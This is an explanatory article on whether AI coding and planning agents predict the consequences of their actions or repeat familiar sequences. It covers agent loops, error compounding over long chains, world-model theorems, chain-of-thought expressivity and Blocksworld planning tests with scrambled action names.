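# Do AI agents reason about how their actions connect, or repeat familiar ones?

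## How an AI agent works and what the question asks

An AI agent is a language model that issues commands, reads the results and issues more commands until it stops. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, reorganise files, update websites and administer databases, and they often let an agent run for a long time without approving each command. How the agent chooses its commands matters because they change real systems. It might work out what a command will change and what later steps will need, or it might issue the command that usually follows such a request, without working out anything about the particular system. An onlooker often cannot tell which the agent did, because the usual command is correct in most cases.

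Memory complicates the question, since an agent with no record of earlier sessions can reason well and still miss a consequence because it lacks one fact.

### The loop

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model produces text. The harness is the software around the model that runs the model's actions and selects the text it receives. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, gives the definition as agent = model + harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, uses the same definition.

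Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through the cycle in Codex, the coding agent on which he works at OpenAI:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes. It usually begins with a reasoning trace, which is text a model writes to itself before it answers or acts. Then it writes either a message to the user or a tool call, meaning a request to run some command.
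3. If the model wrote a tool call, the harness runs the command and adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the whole lengthened prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call in it.

In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model writes some reasoning and outputs a command to print the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the model's next input. The complete record of a run, including the reasoning, actions and results, is called a trajectory.

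Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a language model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so the software has to replay the entire conversation each time. At the fortieth command, the model's only record of the first thirty-nine is the text the harness has kept. That text has to fit in the context window, which holds all the text the model can process at one time.

Nothing in this setup requires the agent to plan. Barbaste and colleagues found that the smallest agent in their collection, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of code around a single tool. Its scores on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the developers reported these scores themselves, for different models and at different dates. Some harnesses, such as Codex, give the model a tool for writing down a plan. But *From Agent Loops to Structured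 Graphs* (2026) points out that in the plain loop, the dependencies between steps exist only as text in the context window. If an analysis needs two files and the agent has read only one, nothing in the loop stops it from starting the analysis.

The loop also lets an agent work with little foresight. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns robots, restricts the model to one action per turn because physical consequences are hard to predict. The robot acts and observes the result before deciding on the next step. A coding agent can work the same way, by editing a file, running the tests, reading the error and editing again. This works well as long as mistakes are easy to undo.

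### Changing a live database

Suppose an online shop keeps phone numbers in a column of its customer table, but a new version of its software needs them in a separate table. The owner closes the shop for the evening and asks an agent to make the switch. The agent must back up the database, change the schema (the layout of tables and columns), and deploy the new version, which reopens the shop. The schema change uses a script that copies the numbers into a new table and deletes the old column.

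The state is the set of facts about the environment that determine what an action will do. Here it includes whether a backup exists, which tables exist and whether customers are placing orders. A precondition is what must be true for an action to work, and an effect is what the action changes.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Back up the database | The shop is closed, so the data stay still during the copy | A current copy of the data exists |
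| Change the schema | A current backup exists | The new table holds the numbers; the old column is gone |
| Deploy the new version | The new table exists | The shop is open and saves new numbers to the new table |

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. If *s*₀ is the starting state and *s*ᵢ is the state after the *i*-th action, the plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ works when the precondition of each *a*ᵢ holds in *s*ᵢ₋₁ and the final state *s*ₙ is what the owner asked for. Only one of the six possible orders of the three actions works: make the backup, change the schema, then deploy. If the agent deploys first, the new version tries to save phone numbers to a table that does not exist, and every number a customer enters before the table is created is lost. If the agent changes the schema before making the backup and the copying script has a bug, the script deletes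 the only good copy of the numbers, and a later backup will contain the damaged data.

The computer enforces some preconditions but not others. A command that needs a missing table fails, and the agent reads the error and tries something else. A schema change runs equally well without a backup, because the backup matters only to someone who wants the data to survive a mistake. Trial and error doesn't help here, since the first sign of trouble is the loss of the data. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, says the software can reverse edits to files but not changes to databases or deployments.

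The example also involves three abilities that are often grouped together as "reasoning". Planning is finding the safe order. Foresight is predicting what an action will change and using that prediction to choose what to do. Here, the agent expects the old column to disappear, so it waits until a copy exists. State tracking is keeping an accurate account of the state as actions and outside events change it. If a colleague reopens the shop for an hour after the backup, the backup is out of date, but the agent's list of completed steps doesn't change. An agent could correctly predict the effects of every command on the state it last recorded and still lose an hour of orders because that state was outdated. The harness can do some of the tracking for the model. For example, according to Anthropic, Claude Code inserts a note into the conversation when a file that the model read earlier changes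 on disk.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write all this compactly. The environment moves to its next state by

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ Ψ(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

which means that the present state and the action together fix the odds of what comes next. The agent chooses by

*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*),

where *o*ₜ is what it observes, *m*ₜ is what it retrieves from memory and *Q* is the task. The state *s*ₜ does not appear in the second formula: the agent has to make do with observations of it. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave out whatever happens inside π, the agent's policy. The dispute is about what happens there.

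### Matching and prediction

On the pattern-matching account, the agent chooses an action because the request resembles earlier cases, without working out what the action would do in the current state. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) defends a strong version of this account, on which language models perform "universal approximate retrieval," rebuilding a likely continuation word by word from what they absorbed in training. It also argues that nothing in their training suggests that they do any principled search for a plan.

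On the prediction account, the agent uses a world model, which is anything, inside or outside the agent, that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, write the prediction as *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *f̂*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where the hats mark estimates. The agent feeds a candidate action into *f̂*, then feeds the predicted state back in with the next candidate, and so looks several steps ahead without acting on the real system. It then takes the action whose predicted consequences best serve the goal. In the shop, the agent predicts the schema change going wrong with no backup, and rejects that order for this reason.

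An agent can handle many tasks by matching them to earlier ones, and engineers have built systems explicitly designed to do this. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025) describes software that strips the particulars from a request, leaving something like "Book a ticket from … to …", and searches stored requests for a similar one. If it finds one, it reuses the old plan with the new cities filled in. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes a similar system that matches requests by keyword. After a successful run, the software removes names and numbers from the record and stores the rest as a template. A large model writes a new plan only when no template fits. These shortcuts work because familiar tasks are repetitive. *AgenticCache* (2026) finds that the same steps tend to follow one another in the tasks of embodied agents. It illustrates this with a statistical model that predicts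 each next step in trajectories of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, from the previous step alone.

The stored plans are correct because a person or an earlier run already worked out the dependencies. Once a database administrator has written "back up, migrate, deploy" in a guide, anyone can copy the sequence without working out the order again. A correct plan for a familiar job is therefore weak evidence that an agent predicted what its actions would do. The evidence is even weaker if the test's problems or solutions were in the model's training data, which is called contamination. A sensible reasoning trace is not conclusive either, because the agent could be repeating a familiar sentence such as "I should take a backup first."

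Few researchers would say that agents only reason about consequences or only repeat familiar actions, and research on learning in animals and machines also suggests a mix. That research distinguishes model-free from model-based choice. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that model-free methods look up a stored value for each action, which takes little computation but adapts poorly when the environment changes. Model-based methods simulate consequences, which takes more computation. Many methods combine the two, for example by searching a few moves ahead and then using stored values to judge the positions reached. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) reports modelling work that places another method between them in efficiency and flexibility. This method stores which states tend to follow each state.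 For language-model agents, Cui and colleagues describe research in which planning before every action hurt performance on long tasks, while never planning limited it. A good agent would presumably rely on familiar actions most of the time and predict consequences when doing so matters.

The boundary is also blurred because even a plain policy can be read as containing a model of the world, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes. The paper also notes that "world model" has no settled meaning. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which its policy encodes. The claim that an agent holds predictive information somewhere is therefore modest. It is harder to show that its choices change when the predicted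 consequences change, which an experimenter can test by altering the conditions the agent works under.

| What the experimenter does | If the agent matches | If the agent predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the names but keeps the structure | Success falls sharply, since the task no longer resembles known cases | Success holds up, provided the agent knows what each renamed action does |
| Changes the state midway | The agent carries on with the usual sequence | The agent revises its plan once it learns of the change |
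| Lengthens the chain of actions | Success depends on how familiar the longer sequence is | Success declines gradually as small errors of prediction add up |
| Supplies a misleading past case | The agent copies it | The agent rejects it where its effects do not fit the present state |

In obfuscation, the experimenter replaces a task's meaningful names with random or unfamiliar ones and leaves its structure unchanged. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* recommends the general approach of making retrieval less effective and checking whether performance drops. The test can be unfair to an agent that predicts the effects of its actions. If its knowledge that a "drop" command deletes things is tied to the word "drop", random names remove the facts it needs for prediction, so the experimenter has to state what each renamed action does.

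Animal research offers a precedent for the change-of-state test. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) notes that stored habits can be good policies overall but still send an animal down a blocked path to its goal. An agent needs some way to learn of the change, or the test measures what it was told. Chain length is the least clear way to tell the two accounts apart, because success falls with length under both and only the shape of the decline differs. Researchers dispute whether language models can plan at all. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that they produce plausible plans with no guarantee of correctness.

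### Where an agent's knowledge sits

Whichever way an agent chooses, it needs facts, and it can hold them in its trained weights, its context window or persistent memory.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and they normally stay fixed while the agent works. They hold general knowledge, such as the fact that careful people back up a database before changing its schema. The context window holds what has come up in the current session: the owner's request, the backup command and its output. Persistent memory is information stored outside the model that can be read in later sessions. It is often just a text file of notes, and several current coding agents keep one. An agent could learn from such notes that the backup tool on this server wrote an empty file last month. General knowledge doesn't include that fact, though the agent might still discover the problem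 by opening the backup, if it thinks to check.

An agent without persistent memory still remembers its current session. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that instructions, commands and outputs accumulate in the context window, which does not reset between steps. A new session starts with a fresh window, but a user can reopen an old session and restore its full history.

When the text of a long session approaches the model's limit, most harnesses compact it by having a model write a summary that replaces the older text. Barbaste and colleagues found that seven of the eleven agents they studied summarise automatically at a threshold. Google's Gemini CLI does so once the history passes half of the model's limit, and keeps the most recent 30 per cent word for word. Mini-SWE-agent never summarises and lets the history grow. Summarising loses information, and Anthropic warns that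 detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear. It advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that the harness includes in every request.

Suppose the shop's owner says at the start, "Don't reopen until I've checked the numbers," and the agent then spends three hours repairing the copying script. If the summary leaves out that instruction and the agent deploys, the mistake could be a failure of foresight or a result of the missing instruction. An experimenter can tell which by putting the instruction back and running the last step again. If the agent now waits, the missing instruction caused the mistake, but if it still deploys, the fault lies in how it chose.

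## What theory says about long chains of actions

Moving the shop's phone numbers takes three actions, but an agent that spends three hours repairing a script may take hundreds, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. According to the best-known theoretical argument about such chains, language models are bound to fail at them, however good they are at single steps.

### Compounding errors

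A March 2023 slide deck by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, includes a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed." An autoregressive model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. LeCun's post on the subject, reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, defines *e* as the probability that any one token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun wrote that training can reduce *e* but can't remove the problem. He was still calling these models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

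For an agent the natural unit is the action. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to ask how long a task can get before success falls to some level *s*. Solving *p*ᴴ = *s* gives

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 80% | Length at which success falls to 50% |
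|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

LeCun argues that small errors compound over long tasks. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right, for example, fails almost two-thirds of 100-step tasks. Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same calculation, that cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent complete tasks about ten times longer. A model with 50% step accuracy completes a one-step task half the time. To do as well on tasks of two, four and eight steps, it needs a step accuracy of 71%, 84% and 92%. Each doubling in length takes a smaller gain in accuracy, so progress can appear to level off on tests made of short tasks when it hasn't.

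The algebra is sound, so the dispute is over the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and errors cannot be corrected. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The assumption that fits agents worst is that errors are permanent. A coding agent that breaks a file can run the tests, read the failure and fix the file. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, a step accuracy of 0.99 has the same effect as 0.999, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. A model can also correct itself before it acts. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model thinking in writing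 may write a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the probability of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer.

The assumption that errors are independent fails too, since errors tend to cluster in the tasks an agent misunderstands. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of all tasks and has a 2% chance of error at each step of the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the general point that LeCun's bound is tight only when errors are independent.

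The error rate also isn't constant, because some steps are much harder than others. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines five papers often cited as proof that reliability collapses with length, and finds that each measured decline against something other than raw text length. In one, on multi-digit multiplication, that quantity was the number of partial products and carries, and the model could get nearly any of them wrong. By contrast, eighty of an agent's hundred commands may just list folders and print files, which adds little risk.

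The argument still holds only for steps that nobody can undo. If three of an agent's hundred steps are irreversible, each of those succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent repairs every other mistake, it succeeds about 97% of the time (0.99³). The formula doesn't show how foresight helps. Backing up a database before changing its schema doesn't make the change more likely to work, but it makes a failed change repairable.

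The probability of getting every step right, *p*ⁿ, falls as the chain gets longer, no matter how the agent chooses its steps. A failure at the eightieth command is therefore weak evidence that the agent never had a workable plan.

### Carrying out a plan someone else made

Sinha and colleagues tested this by removing planning from the task. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps and keep track of the total.

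Sinha and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. With one word per turn and no reasoning trace, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. So models can fail long tasks even when they are given a correct plan. Sinha and colleagues argue that other researchers have mistaken such failures for an inability to reason.

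Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. The text might have grown too long for the model to use well, or the model's earlier mistakes might have caused more mistakes. To tell which, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, which points to length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame that problem. But the more errors the researchers planted, the worse every model without a reasoning trace did, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because a language model produces the most likely continuation of its context, and a wrong answer is a more likely continuation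 after many wrong answers.

This is about as close as the experiment comes to the pattern-matching account. The model is continuing a pattern, but one from its own recent behaviour rather than its training data.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for errors that feed on earlier errors. If *q̄* is the error rate with a clean history and *c* measures how strongly past errors raise it, the error rate at step *t* is roughly

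*q*ₜ ≈ *q̄*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹.

With *q̄* at 1% and *c* at 0.02, the rate reaches about 7% by step 100. These values are only illustrative, since the paper presents the formula as a qualitative approximation and doesn't fit it to data. The effect matters less for a task that one mistake ruins, because nothing the model does afterward can change the outcome. It matters most when an agent could otherwise recover, because its earlier mistakes make recovery less likely.

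Planted errors still lowered the accuracy of ordinary models when they were prompted to reason step by step. But a group of Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the task right, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also dropped the reasoning traces of earlier turns from the context, which may have led the models to treat each turn afresh. The traces the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers.

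Telling a model to recheck its previous total was much less effective. It helped the Gemma3 models early in a run, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns did help models without traces. This suits a running total because the latest figure contains everything the model needs from the past. It would suit the shop example less well, because the instruction not to reopen came at the very start and would be deleted.

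Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list of words that each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a reasoning trace, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. With one, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's figure would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These scores date from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four, so the effect of using a trace is now more informative than the ranking.

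Adding numbers is very different from administering a database, where an agent has many possible actions and often more than one good plan. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and found that the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. Nobody manipulated the history in these cases, so some agents may have repeated themselves because they were stuck, rather than because of their earlier errors.

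### What a competent agent must know

Sinha and colleagues show that an agent can fail even when its plan is good. A theorem in *General agents contain world models*, by four researchers at Google DeepMind, specifies how reliably an agent must complete chains of goals, and how long those chains must be, to guarantee that it has a predictive model of a given accuracy.

The theorem describes the environment by its transition probabilities *P*, where each is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have. If *δ* is 0.1,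 the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the best achievable chance, which may be low if the goal is hard.

For any such agent with *n* greater than 1, an outsider can work out an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability just by observing what the agent does when given different goals. The error satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The estimate gets better as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals.

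The proof estimates a probability from a series of choices the agent makes. Suppose a deployment command succeeds 70% of the time. The experimenter offers the agent two goals, getting at most *k* successes in 100 runs or getting more than *k*. Each goal requires a different opening action, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. The agent can't influence the results, so all it can do is pick the likelier goal. A good agent picks "more than 10" when *k* is 10 and "at most 95" when *k* is 95. As *k* rises, a perfect agent switches at about 70, and dividing the switching point by 100 recovers the probability. A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late, but *δ* limits how far off it can be. A hundred runs make a goal of depth 201, and when *δ* is 0.1, the bound puts the estimate within about 5 percentage points of the true probability.

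The researchers also tried the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and these agents failed completely at some goals but did well on average. The recovered model's average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. A second theorem shows that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action while its behaviour reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result, whether that action works 51% of the time or 99%, so a lookup table from situations to actions would be enough. This fits the pattern-matching account rather well, because matching can be enough for single steps. The first theorem rules out matching without predictive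 knowledge only for agents that reliably handle many different chains of steps.

Even then, as the paper acknowledges, the theorem doesn't prove that the agent uses its predictive knowledge to plan. A large store of remembered cases would count as a world model if someone could recover the probabilities from its answers, whether or not the agent simulated the consequences of its actions.

The guarantee is also weakest for rare events. If a copying script corrupts the data once in a thousand runs, the error bound for an agent with *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability of corruption. The agent could treat corruption as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Rare events like this matter when deciding whether an agent needs a backup.

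Several other assumptions don't match an agent's working conditions. The theorem requires an environment that the agent can observe completely, with a finite number of states and probabilities that never change. A database agent sees only the output of its commands, and its colleagues change things while it works. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, because the proof needs it to keep returning to the same state to try again. Deleting the only copy of a table breaks this assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that may see only part of the environment and may choose actions at random. The extended theorem also requires less general competence than the original.

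The theorem covers new goals in a familiar environment. According to *General agents contain world models*, an agent that must handle a changed environment needs to know strictly more, because it may need to know which of two linked facts causes the other. For example, suppose orders stop whenever a shop's website shows a maintenance notice. An agent that knows only this correlation can plan well until someone removes the notice while the shop is still closed, when the agent may wrongly expect orders to resume.

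### Why writing things down helps

An agent can have all the knowledge it needs and still be unable to work through a long chain without writing down the steps. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however long the problem is. Suppose someone swaps the names of five files a hundred times and asks which name now belongs to the customer data. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one, so the natural method takes a hundred steps in order. A model that has to answer at once must fit the whole calculation into its fixed layers. If it can write down the arrangement after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the last arrangement it wrote.

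In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from writing tokens before it answers. They expressed the number of these tokens relative to the length *n* of its input.

| Tokens written first | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
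| About log *n* | At most L, the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About *n* | Anything a finite automaton can compute, and some harder problems |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule. It can do any state tracking in which the state has a limited number of possible values, including tracking the five files. Without written steps, no transformer can simulate every automaton on inputs of every length, unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are equal. The proof for the other rows shows how a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens.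 Each token records part of the machine's situation, which the transformer reads back at the next step. Later work is consistent with these results. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps put them inside TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes another team's proof that written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

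The limits in the table apply to every transformer that fits the mathematical model, however well trained. But a limit that appears only as inputs grow doesn't prevent a real model from handling a short chain without writing anything. The positive results are much weaker evidence about a particular agent. They show that suitable weights exist for an idealised transformer with simplified attention and a slightly modified design, but not that training would produce them.

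Adding a list of numbers belongs to TC⁰, so in theory a transformer could do it without any written steps, but when Sinha and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, it failed on lists of more than six. When they replaced the numbers with 2×2 matrices to multiply, which probably does require serial work as the list grows, models without written steps couldn't multiply even two.

An agent can also get serial steps by acting. If it lists the folder after every swap, the computer keeps track of the files and the model only has to read the result. But this doesn't help the agent decide whether to run a command that will delete a column, because it needs the answer before it acts. The agent can use a reasoning trace to work out that answer, and experiments that switch reasoning on and off can test whether it does.

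## Planning tests in which the action names are scrambled

A model that writes out its steps can, in theory, work through a long chain of actions, but it could also be repeating a familiar sequence. To tell the difference, researchers give models problems with complete written rules, replace the familiar words with unfamiliar ones and check the answers with a program. The problems come from automated planning, a branch of AI that since the early 1970s has been building software to find sequences of actions.

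### A problem with four blocks

A formal planning problem comes in two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can be true and each available action's preconditions and effects. The task file lists the objects, everything that is true at the start, and what must be true at the end. Most researchers write both in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and towers of blocks. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one block on another, or unstack one from another. To unstack *a* from *b*, *a* must be on *b*, nothing may be on top of *a*, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds *a*, and *b* has nothing on it.

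*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) includes a four-block task with its usual names replaced. The table shows this version between a plain translation and a version that uses made-up strings, each with a plan that solves it.

| | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *a* is on *b*; *b* is on *c*; *c* and *d* are on the table; *a* and *d* are clear; the hand is empty | *a* craves *b*; *b* craves *c*; planet *c*; planet *d*; province *a*; province *d*; harmony | k7w v4 n8; k7w n8 g2; q2f g2; q2f s7; zu9 v4; zu9 s7; m4t |
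| Goal | *a* is on *d*; *c* is on *a* | *a* craves *d*; *c* craves *a* | k7w v4 s7; k7w g2 v4 |
| Plan | Unstack *a* from *b*; stack *a* on *d*; unstack *b* from *c*; put down *b*; pick up *c*; stack *c* on *a* | Feast *a* *b*; overcome *a* *d*; feast *b* *c*; succumb *b*; attack *c*; overcome *c* *a* | xo3 v4 n8; r8b v4 s7; xo3 n8 g2; j5n n8; h1v g2; r8b g2 v4 |

The order matters in every column. If the hand puts *c* on *a* first, *a* can't move onto *d* until *c* comes off. The same is true under the disguised rules, because once *c* craves *a*, "province *a*" is false, and every action that could move *a* requires it to be true. Someone who applies the rules can therefore solve all three versions, though the second and third take more patience, while relying on what usually follows the word "stack" works only for the first.

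Scrambling the names doesn't affect a classical planner, a program that searches through the possible states, because it doesn't use what the names mean. The test is also fair to language models, because the prompt gives every precondition and effect under the new names.

### Early models and approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues, most of them at Arizona State University, built these disguises into the benchmark *PlanBench* (2022). Each domain comes in one version with its ordinary names, one with misleading words and one with random strings. The Blocksworld version with misleading words became known as Mystery Blocksworld.

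The early results were poor. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports scores on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34% with ordinary names, 4% with misleading words and 2% with random strings. Asking it to write down the state before and after each action raised the score with misleading words to 9% but barely changed the score with ordinary names. An older model, InstructGPT-3, failed on problems it had previously solved when the researchers changed the worked example.

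The group explained the results as approximate retrieval, the strong version of the pattern-matching account. On this theory, a model writes the kind of plan that usually accompanies words like those in the prompt, so its success should depend on the wording, as it did in these tests.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) later tested the theory more directly in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* by putting a dictionary of the disguised names in the prompt. Language models are good at translation, so a model that could combine translating with planning should do much better at Mystery Blocksworld with this help. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. They also tested newer models without built-in reasoning traces. The best, LLaMA 3.1 405B, reached 63% on ordinary Blocksworld, but none reached 5% on the disguised version.

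*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model trained specifically to write plans. It solved none of the disguised Blocksworld problems and tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead of the ones in the prompt. When given the first disguised action as a hint, it soon went back to the old names. This is a very clear case of pattern matching, although training on a single vocabulary may have encouraged it.

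In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the same 600 problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. The random-string problems were also written in PDDL instead of English, so the format may explain part of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%. The group now described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as apparently trained to be an approximate reasoner.

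The researchers didn't think o1-preview reasoned reliably. On 110 larger problems that needed plans of at least 20 steps, it solved 24%, even with ordinary action names. They also gave it 100 problems with contradictory goals. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54, which suggests that it often produced something that looked like a plan without checking that it reached the goal. A standard planner, Fast Downward, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more per problem.

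Some newer models can solve nearly all Mystery Blocksworld problems. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system that hands problems to an external planner and compared it with language models working alone. Alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the Mystery problems, but GPT-5.4 solved only 33%.

GPT-5.4's low score is hard to trust, partly because the model averaged 28% across four PlanBench sets while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5-mini also graded each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, even though a problem can have several correct plans. When GPT-5.4 only had to write each problem in PDDL for the planner, the system solved every Mystery problem, so the model probably hadn't misread the rules.

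### Harder problems and a stricter check

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much larger problems and checked the plans with VAL, a program that confirms every action in a plan is allowed. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and a planner's solutions to some tasks had more than 1,000 steps.

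Each model received the domain and task files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. For the second half of the experiment, the researchers replaced all action, fact and object names with random strings.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) | Change |
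|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

GPT-4.1 solved some tasks with familiar names but none with scrambled ones, as the retrieval theory predicts. The later models still solved some scrambled tasks. GPT-5 wrote 152 valid plans in meaningless strings for newly created tasks, which approximate retrieval of familiar wording can't explain. But scrambling lowered the total of every model that had solved anything, so familiar names still help. They also reduce the amount of reasoning needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning traces for the scrambled tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have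 caused a few of its failures.

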